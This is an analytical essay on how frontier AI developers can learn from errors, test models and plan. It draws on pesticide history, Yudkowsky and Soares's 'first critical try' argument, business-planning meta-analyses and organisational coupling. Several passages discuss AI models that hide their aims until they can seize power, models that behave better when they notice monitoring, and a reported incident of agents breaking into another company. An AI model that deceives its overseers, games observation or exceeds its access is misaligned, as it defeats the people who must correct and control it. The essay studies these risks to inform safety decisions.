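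Errors in the use of pesticides took longer to correct. By the 1920s, arsenic in some orchard soils had reached 600 parts per million, more than forty times the natural level, and growers struggled to keep young trees alive. In 1919 Boston's health department began seizing apples and pears from the western states, some of which carried over twenty times the residue accepted in world trade. Farmers later moved from arsenic to DDT and then to less persistent chemicals. Morone and Woodhouse concluded that the long delays had slowed learning without preventing it, and that most consumers were safer from pesticides than they had been a generation earlier.

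They considered the newer organophosphates, which break down faster than DDT, much less dangerous to consumers, but that judgement now looks too favourable. In 2000 the US Environmental Protection Agency agreed with manufacturers to end nearly all household uses of one of these chemicals, chlorpyrifos, because of the risk to children. Learning from DDT had corrected a visible error but led to another that took longer to notice.

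The wider record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Morone and Woodhouse considered only the United States, and acknowledged that it might have been lucky. They mention the 1984 leak from an American company's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand people. They were less optimistic about the greenhouse effect, because it was uncertain whether governments could avert a global danger that arose from central parts of people's way of life. A frontier developer has a similar difficulty, because its main product is also the source of the danger.

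### What is a test worth?

Advance testing delays deployment, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends heavily on whether people can repair the harm a model might cause. In an example with invented numbers, a developer would gain 10 by deploying a model now, but the model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. The developer could wait for a test, which costs 2 and catches 80% of harmful models. If the test catches a harmful model, the developer doesn't deploy it and loses the gain of 10.

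Suppose first that the harm can be repaired for 40. Deploying now is worth 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 8 on average. If the developer waits, the test has a 4% chance of stopping a harmful model and a 1% chance of letting one through. Waiting is therefore worth 0.96 × 10 − 2 − 0.01 × 40 = 7.2 on average, so the developer should deploy without the test.

Now suppose that the harm is permanent and costs 400. The same calculations give very different results:

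| | Deploy now | Wait for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Repairable harm, cost 40 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Permanent harm, cost 400 | −10 | 3.6 |

The model is no more likely to cause harm than before, and the test is no better. With these numbers, waiting is better once the loss from the harm exceeds 60. The calculation also leaves out what the developer learns from deploying. That learning makes deployment more attractive when harm is repairable, but it may come too late to help anyone after a permanent loss.

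The example also shows that people who disagree about the odds can still agree on what to do. If the harm is permanent, someone who puts its probability at 1% and someone who puts it at 8% should both prefer the test to deploying now or giving up the model. If the harm is repairable, both should deploy now, though it is a close call for the second person because the test becomes worthwhile at a little over 8%.

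They do need to agree that the test works. If the harm would be permanent and the risk is 5%, the developer would do better to abandon the model than to rely on a test that catches less than about 62% of harmful models. A developer can estimate the catch rate of a test for flattery by trying it on models it knows are flattering. But it has no models that have seized power to try a test on, so it has to guess how well it could detect one.

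### Must alignment succeed on the first critical try?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that trial and error cannot solve alignment, because developers can practise only on AIs too weak to overpower humanity. If progress continues, a developer will eventually run an AI that could overpower humanity if it tried. That AI will have different abilities and options from earlier ones, so methods that worked before may fail. If they do, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. They conclude that alignment has to succeed on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try".

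Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers can learn a good deal beforehand. They compare the situation to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't retrieve after launch. Probes have failed for reasons that ground tests did not reveal, even though engineers understand rockets far better than anyone understands how a large AI model works inside. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should halt the development of superhuman AI.

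An argument like this is hard to check against evidence. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used this argument to test a method for judging whether decision-makers understand a safety argument well enough to act on it. They found that a safety argument can rest on direct measurements of the system when uncertainty is low, but may have to rest on structural and theoretical reasoning when uncertainty is very high. Those who have replied to Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on such reasoning, since they have no measured success rate to cite either.

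The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to make the claim more precise in "On 'First Critical Tries' in AI Alignment" (2024). He connected it to the first moment at which AIs could disempower humanity if they tried, and distinguished several ways that moment could arrive. A single AI might be able to take over, or several might if they coordinated. Many AIs might also seek power separately, over a short or long period, and leave humans with little control even though the AIs had no common plan.

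Carlsmith thought people could plausibly avoid ever putting a single AI in the first position, and that they should work towards this. For example, a developer could limit what each system can access and spread powerful systems among different operators. He thought the other situations would be harder to avoid in an economy full of superhuman AIs. This is more useful to a developer than a yes or no answer, because part of the problem then depends on access and power, which the developer can influence. But separate systems offer little protection if they were all trained the same way and share the same flaw.

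In a 2025 strategy document, OpenAI says it no longer regards artificial general intelligence as a single transformative moment and now sees continuous progress through a series of increasingly capable systems, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses developers' safety practices. On this view, a developer can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and there may be no single try on which everything depends.

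The main argument for iterative deployment is that the public will find faults that a company's testers miss, as users did with GPT-4o. Gradual releases also give schools, banks and governments time to adapt while the systems are still fairly weak, and they may keep the difference between one public system and the next small. If a company kept its models private for three years and then released the latest, the public would face all the changes at once.

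A developer can learn by trial and error only from failures it can see. Users quickly report a model that flatters them, but they have no way to report one that hides its aims until it has a better opportunity to act on them. Public release also comes too late to reveal dangers that arise while the company is still using a model internally. And each release may push competitors to move faster, which leaves every developer less time to learn from the previous one. The case for iterative deployment is thus much stronger for misuse and ordinary faults than for a model that deliberately hides its aims.

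Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) assumes that general capabilities won't make large, sudden jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. It concludes that developers can therefore test their safety approach repeatedly and find flaws that appear only as capabilities improve. They can also prepare for the capabilities that might plausibly arise over the next few increases in scale, and leave more powerful systems until later.

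Even if AI improves in small steps, those steps could come quickly. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will automate research and speed up its own development. A developer might then go through the same steps in weeks, with very little time to study each one. Shah and colleagues also say that severe harms require a different approach from most other risks, because developers can't wait to observe such harms before deciding how to prevent them. Their position is therefore closer to Morone and Woodhouse's than to simple trial and error.

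Even if Shah and colleagues are right that AI systems' abilities will progress gradually, their behaviour might not change gradually. A clerk who wants to rob his employer, for example, might handle every payment honestly while his signing limit rises from £1,000 to £5,000 to £20,000, then take the money and disappear once he can sign for £1 million. The auditors could not have learned from his years of honest work what he would do at the last step. An AI that wanted power and understood its position might behave in the same way.

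One answer is that a badly aligned AI is unlikely to be so patient from the beginning. Earlier and clumsier systems would probably act too soon, fail, and put people on their guard. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes a warning of this general kind, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Such early failures make it less likely that the first serious one will come without warning. But developers learn only about the systems that give themselves away, and training out the behavior that exposed them may produce a model that is better aligned or one that is better at hiding.

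### Smooth averages and sudden jumps

Progress in 2026 looks smooth or sudden depending on the measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), it gave OpenAI's newest model a score of 167, compared with 150 for the company's GPT-5 in August 2025. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to the trend of 14 points a year that Epoch has measured since September 2024.

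Scores on individual benchmarks rose much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. The best frontier model scored about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, less than six weeks later.

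A similar change occurred in mathematics. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI (September 2026) in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch corrected errors in the problems between the two dates, but the corrections alone could hardly explain so large a difference.

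An average can rise smoothly even when each skill in it improves suddenly. If each release takes a different one of ten skills from 0% to 100%, the average rises by 10 points per release. The index's steady rise is therefore poor evidence that any particular dangerous skill will develop gradually. It is still good evidence for Google DeepMind's assumption about general capabilities, though not a direct test of it, because the index doesn't measure how much computing power and research went into each gain.

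Steady improvement can also produce a jump on a single task. Suppose a model must get all ten stages of a task right. If it succeeds at each stage 80% of the time, it completes the task about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 95% per stage it completes the task about 60% of the time, and at 99% about 90%. Cyberattacks often work like this too, and their victims care only about whether the whole attack succeeds. Evaluators therefore have good reason to measure the stages separately, because they would see moderate progress on each stage and could predict the jump, which gives them some warning before a model can complete the whole task.

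Developers can also get a misleading result by testing a model with the wrong software around it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one set-up and 99.9% on the same day with another, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working information. The ARC Prize Foundation reported both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and treats the lower one as the fair comparison between companies. The higher score matters more to a safety team, because an attacker would use whichever set-up worked best. A company that had tested only the first set-up would have underestimated what its model could do.

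These figures are evidence against a leap in general ability from harmless to superhuman in a single release, but they don't settle the dispute about the first critical try. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on such a leap, because an AI whose abilities grow smoothly could still become just capable enough to take over. To judge how it would behave then, developers need evidence about its aims, which capability scores don't provide.

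## Does comprehensive planning help firms in fast-changing conditions?

Trial and error can't protect a developer from errors that it would not notice or could not survive, so it has to think more about those beforehand, as comprehensive planners recommend. Critics of comprehensive planning reply that thorough analysis fails when conditions change quickly, because the facts go out of date before anyone has finished studying them. Business researchers have tested this objection since the early 1980s, mainly by comparing the results of firms that analyse a great deal with those of firms that analyse less.

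### Sawmills and paint makers

James Fredrickson and Terence Mitchell published the best-known early test in 1984. They chose the American forest products industry as an example of an unstable industry because its sales rise and fall sharply with house building. Executives at 27 firms read about an imaginary company with a strategic problem and answered questions about how their own firms would handle it. Fredrickson and Mitchell scored the answers for comprehensiveness and found that the more comprehensive firms had performed worse.

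Fredrickson used the same method in a companion study of 38 firms that made paint and coatings, a much steadier business. The firms that planned more comprehensively had done better.

Fredrickson and Mitchell argued that executives in a stable industry can work out which variables matter and how they affect the firm. In an unstable industry, executives face "a changing list of opportunities and threats that defy thorough understanding" (quoted in Forbes, 2007, *Reconsidering the Strategic Implications of Decision Comprehensiveness*). They then learn less from analysis, even though it takes more effort.

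Other researchers predicted the opposite. They thought that executives in a stable industry already know it from experience, while those in a turbulent one have to keep gathering information to learn whether an opportunity will last. Fredrickson and Mitchell could answer that this information is useless if conditions change again before the executives act on it.

The two 1984 studies couldn't settle the question, because sawmills and paint factories differ in many ways besides stability. It is also unclear whether thorough analysis hurt the sawmills' results or poor results prompted the analysis. American house building had slumped in the early 1980s, and a mill that was losing money had good reason to study its options more carefully than one that was doing well.

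### Fast deciders in the computer industry

L. J. Bourgeois and Kathleen Eisenhardt reached a different conclusion in their 1988 study of four microcomputer firms. The more successful firms analysed their options carefully but decided quickly, and they carried out bold strategies in cautious steps.

Eisenhardt then looked at eight such firms to find out how some of them decided so fast. Her team interviewed every member of each firm's top management and reconstructed one or two major decisions per firm, asking what had happened and when rather than what people thought of it. Four firms took an average of 2.8 months over these decisions, and the other four took 14. The two groups differed in several ways:

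| | Fast firms | Slow firms |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Current figures on operations and competitors | Few current figures, and in one case a long forecast |
| Options | Usually three or four, all at the same time | Two, often one after the other |
| Advice | From everyone, but mostly from one or two experienced colleagues | No such adviser, or an inexperienced one |
| Disagreement | The team sought consensus, and failing that the chief executive chose | The team waited for consensus, a deadline or a resignation |
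| Links between decisions | Executives fitted decisions to one another and to budgets and schedules | Executives took each decision separately |

The fast firms' extra information was mostly about the present. Executives at a firm that Eisenhardt calls Zap checked new orders every day and engineering schedules every week. Executives at Omicron, a slow firm, spent about six months forecasting technical trends. Eisenhardt concluded that current information may speed up decisions, but information meant to predict the future does not.

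The fast firms also studied several options lightly, while the slow ones studied one in depth. Executives at a slow firm, Presidential, spent nine months exploring a single product idea, and when it fell through they took another five months to find a replacement. Zap needed cash, so its executives negotiated with several possible partners while also pursuing bank loans, venture capital and a sale of shares to the public. When their preferred partner withdrew, they quickly signed with their second choice. Eisenhardt described this approach as a mix of comprehensive and noncomprehensive methods.

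She found that fast firms fitted their decisions together. This is her most surprising finding for an incrementalist, who would expect that work to slow them down. Executives at Triumph, a fast firm, took six weeks to choose a new strategic direction. In the same six weeks they settled the design of a new product, scheduled three product releases, drew up a budget for the whole firm and prepared a fallback plan to sell its technology. Omicron's executives, facing a similar decision, spent a year deciding whether to change direction and six more months choosing a new one. By the end of the study they still hadn't revised the firm's budgets or engineering priorities.

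Eisenhardt suggested that fitting an option to a budget and a schedule helps executives tell sooner whether it will work. Concrete details may also calm people who would otherwise put off a frightening choice. This did not require the kind of elaborate planning system that Quinn had criticised as paper-shuffling. Executives at one fast firm summarised their strategy in three pages, and the fast teams mostly kept track in their heads of how their decisions fitted together.

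That is easier in a small firm. The firms in the study had between 50 and 500 employees, and a handful of executives could know most of what was going on. A frontier developer may employ thousands of people, and its executives can't know the details of security, testing and training. Eisenhardt's finding also concerns major decisions made by one top team, so it doesn't show that a company works faster when every department has to clear its plans with the others.

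All four fast firms did well after the study. Sales at Promise, for example, rose by 500%. Among the slow firms, Presidential's sales fell by 30% in a year and Neutron went bankrupt. Earlier success can't easily explain the speed of every fast firm, because Promise and Triumph were both struggling when Eisenhardt's team visited them. Omicron recovered after a new chief executive sped up its decisions, though he made other changes too.

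Eisenhardt called her own evidence on performance tenuous. She studied only eight firms and drew her propositions from the same cases she used to support them. The fast firms may simply have had more capable executives, who decided quickly and also designed better computers.

Her results and Fredrickson's conflict less than they first appear to. The fast firms considered many options and integrated their decisions well, but did not analyse each option deeply. A single score for comprehensiveness combines all three, so comprehensiveness could appear harmful in one industry and beneficial in another, depending on which of the three varied most among the firms.

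### Two kinds of instability

Forbes thought the dispute had lasted so long partly because researchers were measuring the wrong things. Most of them argued that comprehensiveness improves or worsens decisions, but then tested whether it was associated with better firm performance. Forbes defined decision quality as how accurately a firm's decisions reflect the way its choices lead to outcomes. Decision quality can differ a great deal from performance. A regulator may stop a firm from profiting by a good decision. A thorough-looking process may attract money by impressing investors without improving any decision. And a profitable firm can afford more analysts, in which case performance affects planning rather than the reverse.

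Forbes also complained that researchers treated all instability alike. He distinguished uncertainty, in which people know the odds of each outcome but not which one will occur, from ambiguity, in which they don't know the odds or what produces the outcomes. (His "uncertainty" is roughly what Knight called risk, and his "ambiguity" is closer to Knight's uncertainty.) More information helps people who face uncertainty in Forbes's sense, but in an ambiguous situation it may only give them more theories to argue about.

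Forbes expected comprehensiveness to improve decisions only when enough relevant information exists and its meaning is clear. An executive in an industry of large public companies can get information from rivals' annual reports, while the founder of a start-up in a new industry may not even know who the rivals are. Film studios meet only the first condition, because they have plenty of data on past films but people still disagree about why one succeeded and another failed.

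A developer's safety problems differ in how much information is available and how clear it is. People who run a misuse filter have plenty of clear information, so they should gain from careful analysis. The company may know of very few cases relevant to theft by a foreign intelligence service. Alignment researchers can produce as many test transcripts as they like, but ten thousand more of the same kind wouldn't help them determine whether a well-behaved model has good aims or has noticed the test. They would do better to look for a test that should give different results in those two cases.

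Forbes proposed this but did not test it. He cited some support from a 2004 study of new technology companies by Atuahene-Gima and Li. They argued that the effect of analysis depends on whether a company is unsure what customers want or how the technology will develop, and they found that its effect on new products differed between unstable environments.

### What the pooled studies found

Researchers have also tried to settle the question by meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically. In an early example, *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, Boyd (1991) pooled 29 samples covering 2,496 organisations. He found modest positive correlations between planning and nine measures of performance. He also found extensive problems in how the original researchers had measured planning and performance.

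In *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, George, Walker and Monster (2019) combined 87 correlations from 31 studies of firms and public bodies. They found a small to moderate link between planning and performance, with an average effect size of 0.229 (95% confidence interval 0.186 to 0.271). If both followed a bell curve, about 57% of organisations that planned more than average would also perform better than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

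The link between planning and performance also varied a good deal between settings, so an organisation can't assume that the average applies to it. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the published figures imply that planning is associated with worse performance in roughly one setting out of ten.

George and colleagues found that planning was most strongly linked to performance when researchers measured effectiveness, meaning whether an organisation achieved its goals, and least strongly when they measured efficiency. The link with effectiveness may be partly circular, because an organisation that writes down its goals can more easily claim to have met them. Planning and performance were about as strongly linked in public bodies as in private firms. The link was weaker when researchers measured how many people took part in planning than when they measured how formal it was.

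Of the 31 studies, 27 measured formal planning, meaning how far an organisation follows set steps such as analysing its surroundings and writing goals. Only six measured comprehensiveness, meaning the consideration of many options. George and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, but six studies are too few to rule one out.

Most of the studies took their data on planning and performance from a single source, usually a survey. An executive's optimism or pessimism may skew both ratings in the same direction, which creates a correlation even if planning has no effect. George and colleagues found smaller effects in studies with more than one source. In their model, the estimated link between formal planning and effectiveness in private American firms is 0.42 with a single source and about 0.25 with several.

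They also checked whether journals had published too few disappointing results. One standard test, the Egger test, indicated such a bias, while the Begg test was not statistically significant. They concluded that publication bias must be considered when interpreting the results. They were less cautious when they wrote that the incrementalists' criticisms seem to lack empirical grounding. A positive average counts against the claim that planning is generally useless or harmful, but not against the claim that successful organisations have more resources for it.

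Samba, Tabesh and colleagues (2021), in *Method in the madness?*, pooled earlier studies of comprehensiveness. They found that it was linked to better outcomes when researchers used subjective measures, such as executives' ratings of their firm's success, and concluded that the link was probably an artefact of those measures. They found no sign that the link was stronger or weaker in fast-changing environments, and thought the delay between a decision and the measurement of its results did not matter much.

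Miller and McKee (2021), in *Decision comprehensiveness and the outcomes of firms*, called this meta-analysis generally well conducted but disputed two of its conclusions. They presented new findings that cast doubt on the idea that subjective measures had created the link, and they questioned whether delays were unimportant. A firm pays for its analysis immediately but may not benefit for years, so a study that measures cost and benefit in the same year can miss the benefit.

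The largest of these meta-analyses is also the most favourable to planning. In *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship*, Hamann, Halw and Guenther (2023) analysed 183 samples, 84 of which no earlier meta-analysis had included. They found that corporate planning was associated with better performance, and more strongly so for organisations facing high environmental uncertainty than for those in more stable surroundings. The association was also stronger in larger firms and in manufacturing.

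Hamann and colleagues' result on uncertainty is less secure than it sounds. They report it in their advice to managers, but their summary for researchers lists only two factors that change the strength of the link between planning and performance. These are national culture, in particular how much people dislike uncertainty, and task interdependence, or how far people rely on one another's work. They also warn that the effects they found depend on how researchers measured planning and performance.

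### Why the results can differ

Hamann and colleagues pooled studies of different things than Samba and colleagues did. A formal planning department may consider only one option, and a few executives can weigh many options without a formal procedure. Hamann and colleagues also looked at environmental uncertainty, while Samba and colleagues looked at dynamism, and an industry can have one without the other.

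Forbes's distinction suggests another reason why Samba and colleagues might have found no effect of dynamism. Suppose the link between comprehensiveness and performance is 0.2 in stable industries, 0.4 in fast-changing industries with plenty of clear information, and zero in those with ambiguous information. Researchers who studied equal numbers of both kinds of fast-changing industry would find an average of 0.2, the same as in stable industries, and conclude that speed of change makes no difference. Both sides in the original dispute could then be right about some industries.

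Measurement errors can also push the results in opposite directions. Random errors make a correlation look weaker than it is. If the true correlation is 0.30 and only 70% of the variation in each measure is real, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.21. Hamann and colleagues corrected for random errors. Errors shared between two measures, such as an executive's optimism about both, make the correlation look stronger than it is.

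The dispute over subjective measures is hard to resolve. Company accounts aren't affected by executives' optimism, as their ratings of performance can be, but profits also depend on interest rates, rivals' prices and luck. If researchers find that planning is less strongly linked to profits than to executives' ratings, the ratings may be biased, or the accounts may be a noisier measure of what planning affects.

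The pooled evidence gives little support to the claim that rapid change generally makes comprehensive planning harmful. The sawmills Fredrickson and Mitchell studied may be a real exception, since planning is associated with worse performance in some settings. The evidence that rapid change makes planning more valuable is weaker than the evidence that planning is associated with better performance overall.

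### Does better reasoning cause better results?

Randomly assigning firms to different treatments lets researchers separate cause from correlation. Nobody has randomly assigned large companies to plan comprehensively, but one group of researchers has run four randomized trials in which entrepreneurs learned to reason more like scientists.

Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020) reported the first trial, of 116 Italian start-ups, in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*. In *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) added trials in Milan, Turin and London and analysed all 759 firms together. Most were young businesses, though the London trial also included more established small firms.

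In each trial, two randomly chosen groups attended the same number of sessions on the same subjects, such as how to describe a business model and how to interview customers. The control group could use these tools as it liked. Instructors taught the other group to use them to state a theory of why customers would value the product, derive hypotheses from it and test them. One London entrepreneur who sold electronics theorized that customers didn't care about technical details and only wanted to solve a particular problem. He tested this by advertising some memory cards as solutions for specific devices, and these sold much better than the cards he advertised as ordinary products.

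The training raised the chance that entrepreneurs would abandon their project during the study by about 10 percentage points. About a third of all the firms did so. Trained entrepreneurs also gave up about 2.7 weeks sooner on average. Camuffo and colleagues count this as a benefit because it frees people to work on something better. That is plausible, but the trials couldn't show how the abandoned projects would have turned out.

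Trained firms were also about 8 percentage points more likely to make exactly one radical change to what they sold or whom they sold it to, and about 4 points less likely to make more than two. This finding changed as the research went on. In the first trial, training led to more radical changes. A working-paper version of *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, which covered all four trials, reported fewer in its abstract. The published 2024 version reports that training led firms to make a few changes rather than none or many. Because the researchers arrived at this pattern and its explanation after seeing the data, both need testing on new firms.

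The effect on revenue was positive but uncertain. Trained firms earned about €7,000 more than the others, and the average across the whole sample was nearly €16,000. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly €700 to €13,000. The highest earner took in about €1.49 million, which alone raised its group's average by nearly €4,000. The estimate was positive in all four trials, but it was statistically clear on its own only in Turin.

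These trials give the best causal evidence in this literature because entrepreneurs were randomly assigned to the training and the control group had equal time with instructors. But they do not test comprehensive planning as a whole. The trained entrepreneurs stated a theory and then checked it with small tests, which combines part of each approach. They did not try to examine every option or fit all their decisions into one strategy. The results fit Dryzek and Ripley's argument that people learn more from small trials if they begin with some theory of how things work.

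An alignment team could follow the same method by writing down, before it changes how it trains a model, why the change should make the model more honest and what result would show that this reasoning was wrong. But the entrepreneurs found out within weeks whether customers were buying, while a team working on a model's hidden aims may have no comparable sign of whether its work is succeeding. The study also followed the entrepreneurs for at most 16 months.

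### Profit and survival as measures of safety

Nearly all of this evidence concerns profit, growth, survival or executives' ratings of success. A developer trying to prevent a catastrophe can't assume that whatever improves these outcomes also improves safety.

Disasters are rare, so a company's record is weak evidence of how well it avoids them. If a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careless one has a 2% chance, twenty times as high, then the careful one has a 99% chance of a clean record after ten years and the careless one has an 82% chance. For an investor who first thought a company equally likely to be either, ten clean years would raise the probability that it was the careful one only from 50% to about 55%.

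Profits can be misleading, because precautions cost money every year and usually seem to achieve nothing. Suppose 50 careful companies each earn 10 a year. Another 50 skip precautions and earn 12 each, but each has a 1% chance a year of causing harm of 1,000, nearly all of it to other people. Once that harm is counted, a careless company is worth 2 a year to society on average, compared with 10 for a careful one. But in about 60% of years, no careless company causes a disaster, and a researcher who compared profits would conclude that skipping precautions is the better strategy.

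The researcher might reach the same conclusion in a year with one disaster. If the company responsible lost everything it owned, say 60, the careless companies would still average about 10.6. A company can't lose more than it has, so neither its profits nor its bankruptcy reflects the full harm to the public.

Deciding quickly can also improve a firm's commercial results without improving safety. Eisenhardt's slow firms suffered because they lost customers to rivals while they deliberated. A developer that spent 14 months deciding whether to release a dangerous model might also lose customers, but the delay could still be right. Her findings apply better to safety decisions where waiting is dangerous, such as how to respond when someone may be stealing a model's weights. A team that has already considered several responses and worked out how they fit together will probably act sooner in such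 a case.

Findings about how people make decisions are likely to carry over to safety teams better than findings about profit. Having a fallback when the first method fails, or dropping an idea when the evidence goes against it, affects a safety team's work much as it affects a start-up's. The size of the benefit does not carry over, because a correlation of 0.229 between planning and business performance can't be used to estimate how much planning would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

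Developers could get more directly relevant evidence by measuring the quality of their own decisions, as Forbes recommended to researchers. Before testing a new model, for example, evaluators could forecast its performance on each task and record how much analysis went into each forecast. After a hundred forecasts, the company would know whether the extra analysis had made them more accurate. This works only for questions that later get a clear answer. These include many questions about what a model can do, but very few about what it would do if it could safely disobey.

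## How tightly should the decisions of different teams be linked?

The fast-deciding computer firms Eisenhardt studied linked their major decisions to one another, but in each firm a handful of executives made all of them. In a larger company, different teams make the decisions, and linking those decisions takes meetings, documents and waiting. Whether that effort is worthwhile depends mostly on how each team's work affects the others'.

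### Three kinds of dependence

The sociologist James Thompson gave the classic account in *Organizations in Action* (1967). He distinguished three kinds of dependence between units and matched each with a way of coordinating them:

| Dependence | Example | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Branches of a bank share one reputation and one stock of money | Common rules |
| Sequential | A parts factory supplies an assembly plant | A schedule |
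| Reciprocal | An airline's mechanics supply working aircraft to its flight crews, who bring back aircraft that need repair | Continual adjustment |

Two bank branches may never deal with each other, yet heavy losses at one could bring down both. Common rules on lending are enough, because neither branch needs to know what the other is doing this week. An assembly plant can't start until its parts arrive, so its managers need a schedule as well as common rules. An airline needs both too, but any flight may return with an unexpected fault, so its mechanics and crews also have to keep talking to each other.

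Thompson thought that coordination takes more effort in the same order, so sensible organisations first try to group together people who must constantly adjust to one another. They then place groups close together if they hand work to one another, and use common rules to coordinate the rest. He offered these as propositions about how organisations behave, and didn't measure whether organisations that followed them did better.

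*Structure in 5's* (Mintzberg, 1980) adds direct supervision to Thompson's three coordination tools and divides standardisation into common work processes, common outputs and common skills. A developer could standardise outputs, for example, by fixing what an evaluation report must contain and leaving the evaluators free to change how they run their tests. Readers of the reports would then rarely need to know about the changes.

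### What loose coupling gains and costs

The organisational psychologist Karl Weick argued in "Educational Organizations as Loosely Coupled Systems" (1976) that the parts of a school affect one another less than an organisation chart suggests. A teacher can adapt lessons to an unusual class without changing the rest of the school. If one department does badly, the others can carry on. The school also saves the time and money that closer coordination would take.

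Weick pointed out that these gains come with drawbacks. If a teacher can improve her lessons without involving anyone else, her colleagues may not hear about the improvement for years. At an AI developer, an evaluation team might discover that a model behaves better when its input shows that the company is recording its actions. A loosely coupled safeguards team, unaware of this, could keep testing its filters with the recording visible and get results that are too good.

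Loose coupling can also leave risks that no team is responsible for. Suppose the security team guards the main servers and the evaluators copy a model's weights to a test machine. Each team may assume that the other is protecting the copy, so the weights could be stolen even if both teams do their own jobs perfectly.

In "Loosely Coupled Systems: A Reconceptualization" (1990), Douglas Orton and Weick objected to treating coupling as a single scale from tight to loose. They asked instead whether the parts of a system respond to one another and whether they remain distinct. In a loosely coupled system, the parts do both. A system is decoupled if its parts are distinct but don't respond to one another, and tightly coupled if they respond but aren't distinct.

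A security team is loosely coupled to the evaluators if it sets its own schedule but acts when they report a dangerous new ability. It is decoupled if it never reads their reports. A company that cancels joint meetings to give its teams more freedom might end up with either loose coupling or decoupling. Orton and Weick describe several ways organisations make up for loose links, including strong leadership, shared values and focusing attention on a few selected relationships.

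Much of the early work on loose coupling described schools, where most failures are local and teachers can correct them the following term. It gives a good list of what to look for in a company but doesn't show how loosely teams should be linked when a single gap could be disastrous.

### Two teams and one test network

Suppose a security team could isolate the network on which a company tests its models, and an evaluation team could rewrite its tests to run on an isolated network. The table gives invented values to the company in two versions of the problem:

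| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 5 | 5 |
| Isolation only | 3 | 6 |
| Rewritten tests only | 4 | 7 |
| Both changes | 8 | 8 |

In version A, isolation cuts the old tests off from outside services they need, and the rewritten tests run badly on the open network. If each team considers only its own change and judges it by the value to the company, the security team expects a fall from 5 to 3 and the evaluation team expects a fall from 5 to 4. Both sensibly do nothing, so the company stays at 5 when making both changes would bring it to 8.

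In version B, isolating the network adds 1 and rewriting the evaluators' tests adds 2, whether or not the other change is made. The teams can therefore reach 8 in either order without speaking to each other. A joint plan would reach the same result, but the meetings would take time.

Teams' decisions can be strongly linked without the teams getting stuck. If both changes together were worth 12 in version B, isolation would add 1 before the rewrite and 5 after it. Each step would still be an improvement, so the teams could reach 12 through separate steps. Version A is harder because isolation loses 2 before the rewrite and gains 4 after it. A team can often check for this problem by asking whether its change would be worth making if the other team did nothing.

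Separate decisions can also clash. Suppose isolation alone is worth 7 and the rewritten tests alone are worth 8, but the two together overload the network and are worth only 4. If both teams act in the same week, the company falls from 5 to 4. If both then withdraw their changes, it returns to 5 and the cycle may repeat. The teams can stop the cycle by taking turns, as in Thompson's schedule, but if the security team goes first, the company settles at 7 instead of 8.

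The company can escape from version A if one person compares all four combinations, which takes much less than comprehensive planning. But each extra yes-or-no decision doubles the number of combinations, so twenty decisions have more than a million, which is more than anyone could study.

### From two decisions to many

Daniel Levinthal's "Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes" (1997) examines larger problems of this kind using the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed to study evolution. N is the number of yes-or-no decisions, and K is the number of other decisions that affect how much each one contributes to performance. In the two-team example, N is 2, and K is 1 in version A and 0 in version B.

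In its simplest form, the search works like this:

1. For each decision, a computer draws a random contribution between 0 and 1 for every combination of that decision with the K others that affect it.
2. The company starts from a random set of choices. Its performance is the average of the N contributions.
3. In each period, the company considers changing one decision, and makes the change if its performance would rise.
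4. The company stops when no single change would help.

Researchers picture each set of choices as a point on a landscape, where height represents performance. A company that can't improve by changing any single decision is on a peak, though there may be a much higher one elsewhere. Version A has peaks with heights of 5 and 8, and the teams are on the lower one.

If K is 0, the landscape has a single peak and small steps always lead to it. If K is at its maximum, N − 1, changing any decision gives every contribution a new random value. A set of choices is then a peak if it scores higher than the N sets that differ from it by one decision, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1). The landscape therefore has 2ᴺ/(N + 1) peaks on average, or about 28 for eight decisions and about 50,000 for twenty.

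Levinthal found that a company's starting point had a lasting effect when the landscape had many peaks, because the company tended to climb whichever peak was nearby. He also let companies try long jumps, changing many decisions at once. When their surroundings changed, companies with a high K survived mainly if a long jump succeeded, while those with a low K could adapt by small steps.

K is a property of the work, and a company chooses separately how much its teams consult one another. The company can sometimes reduce K, for instance by building a second, isolated test network and leaving the old one running until the evaluators have moved. This costs more money but replaces one difficult joint decision with several easy ones.

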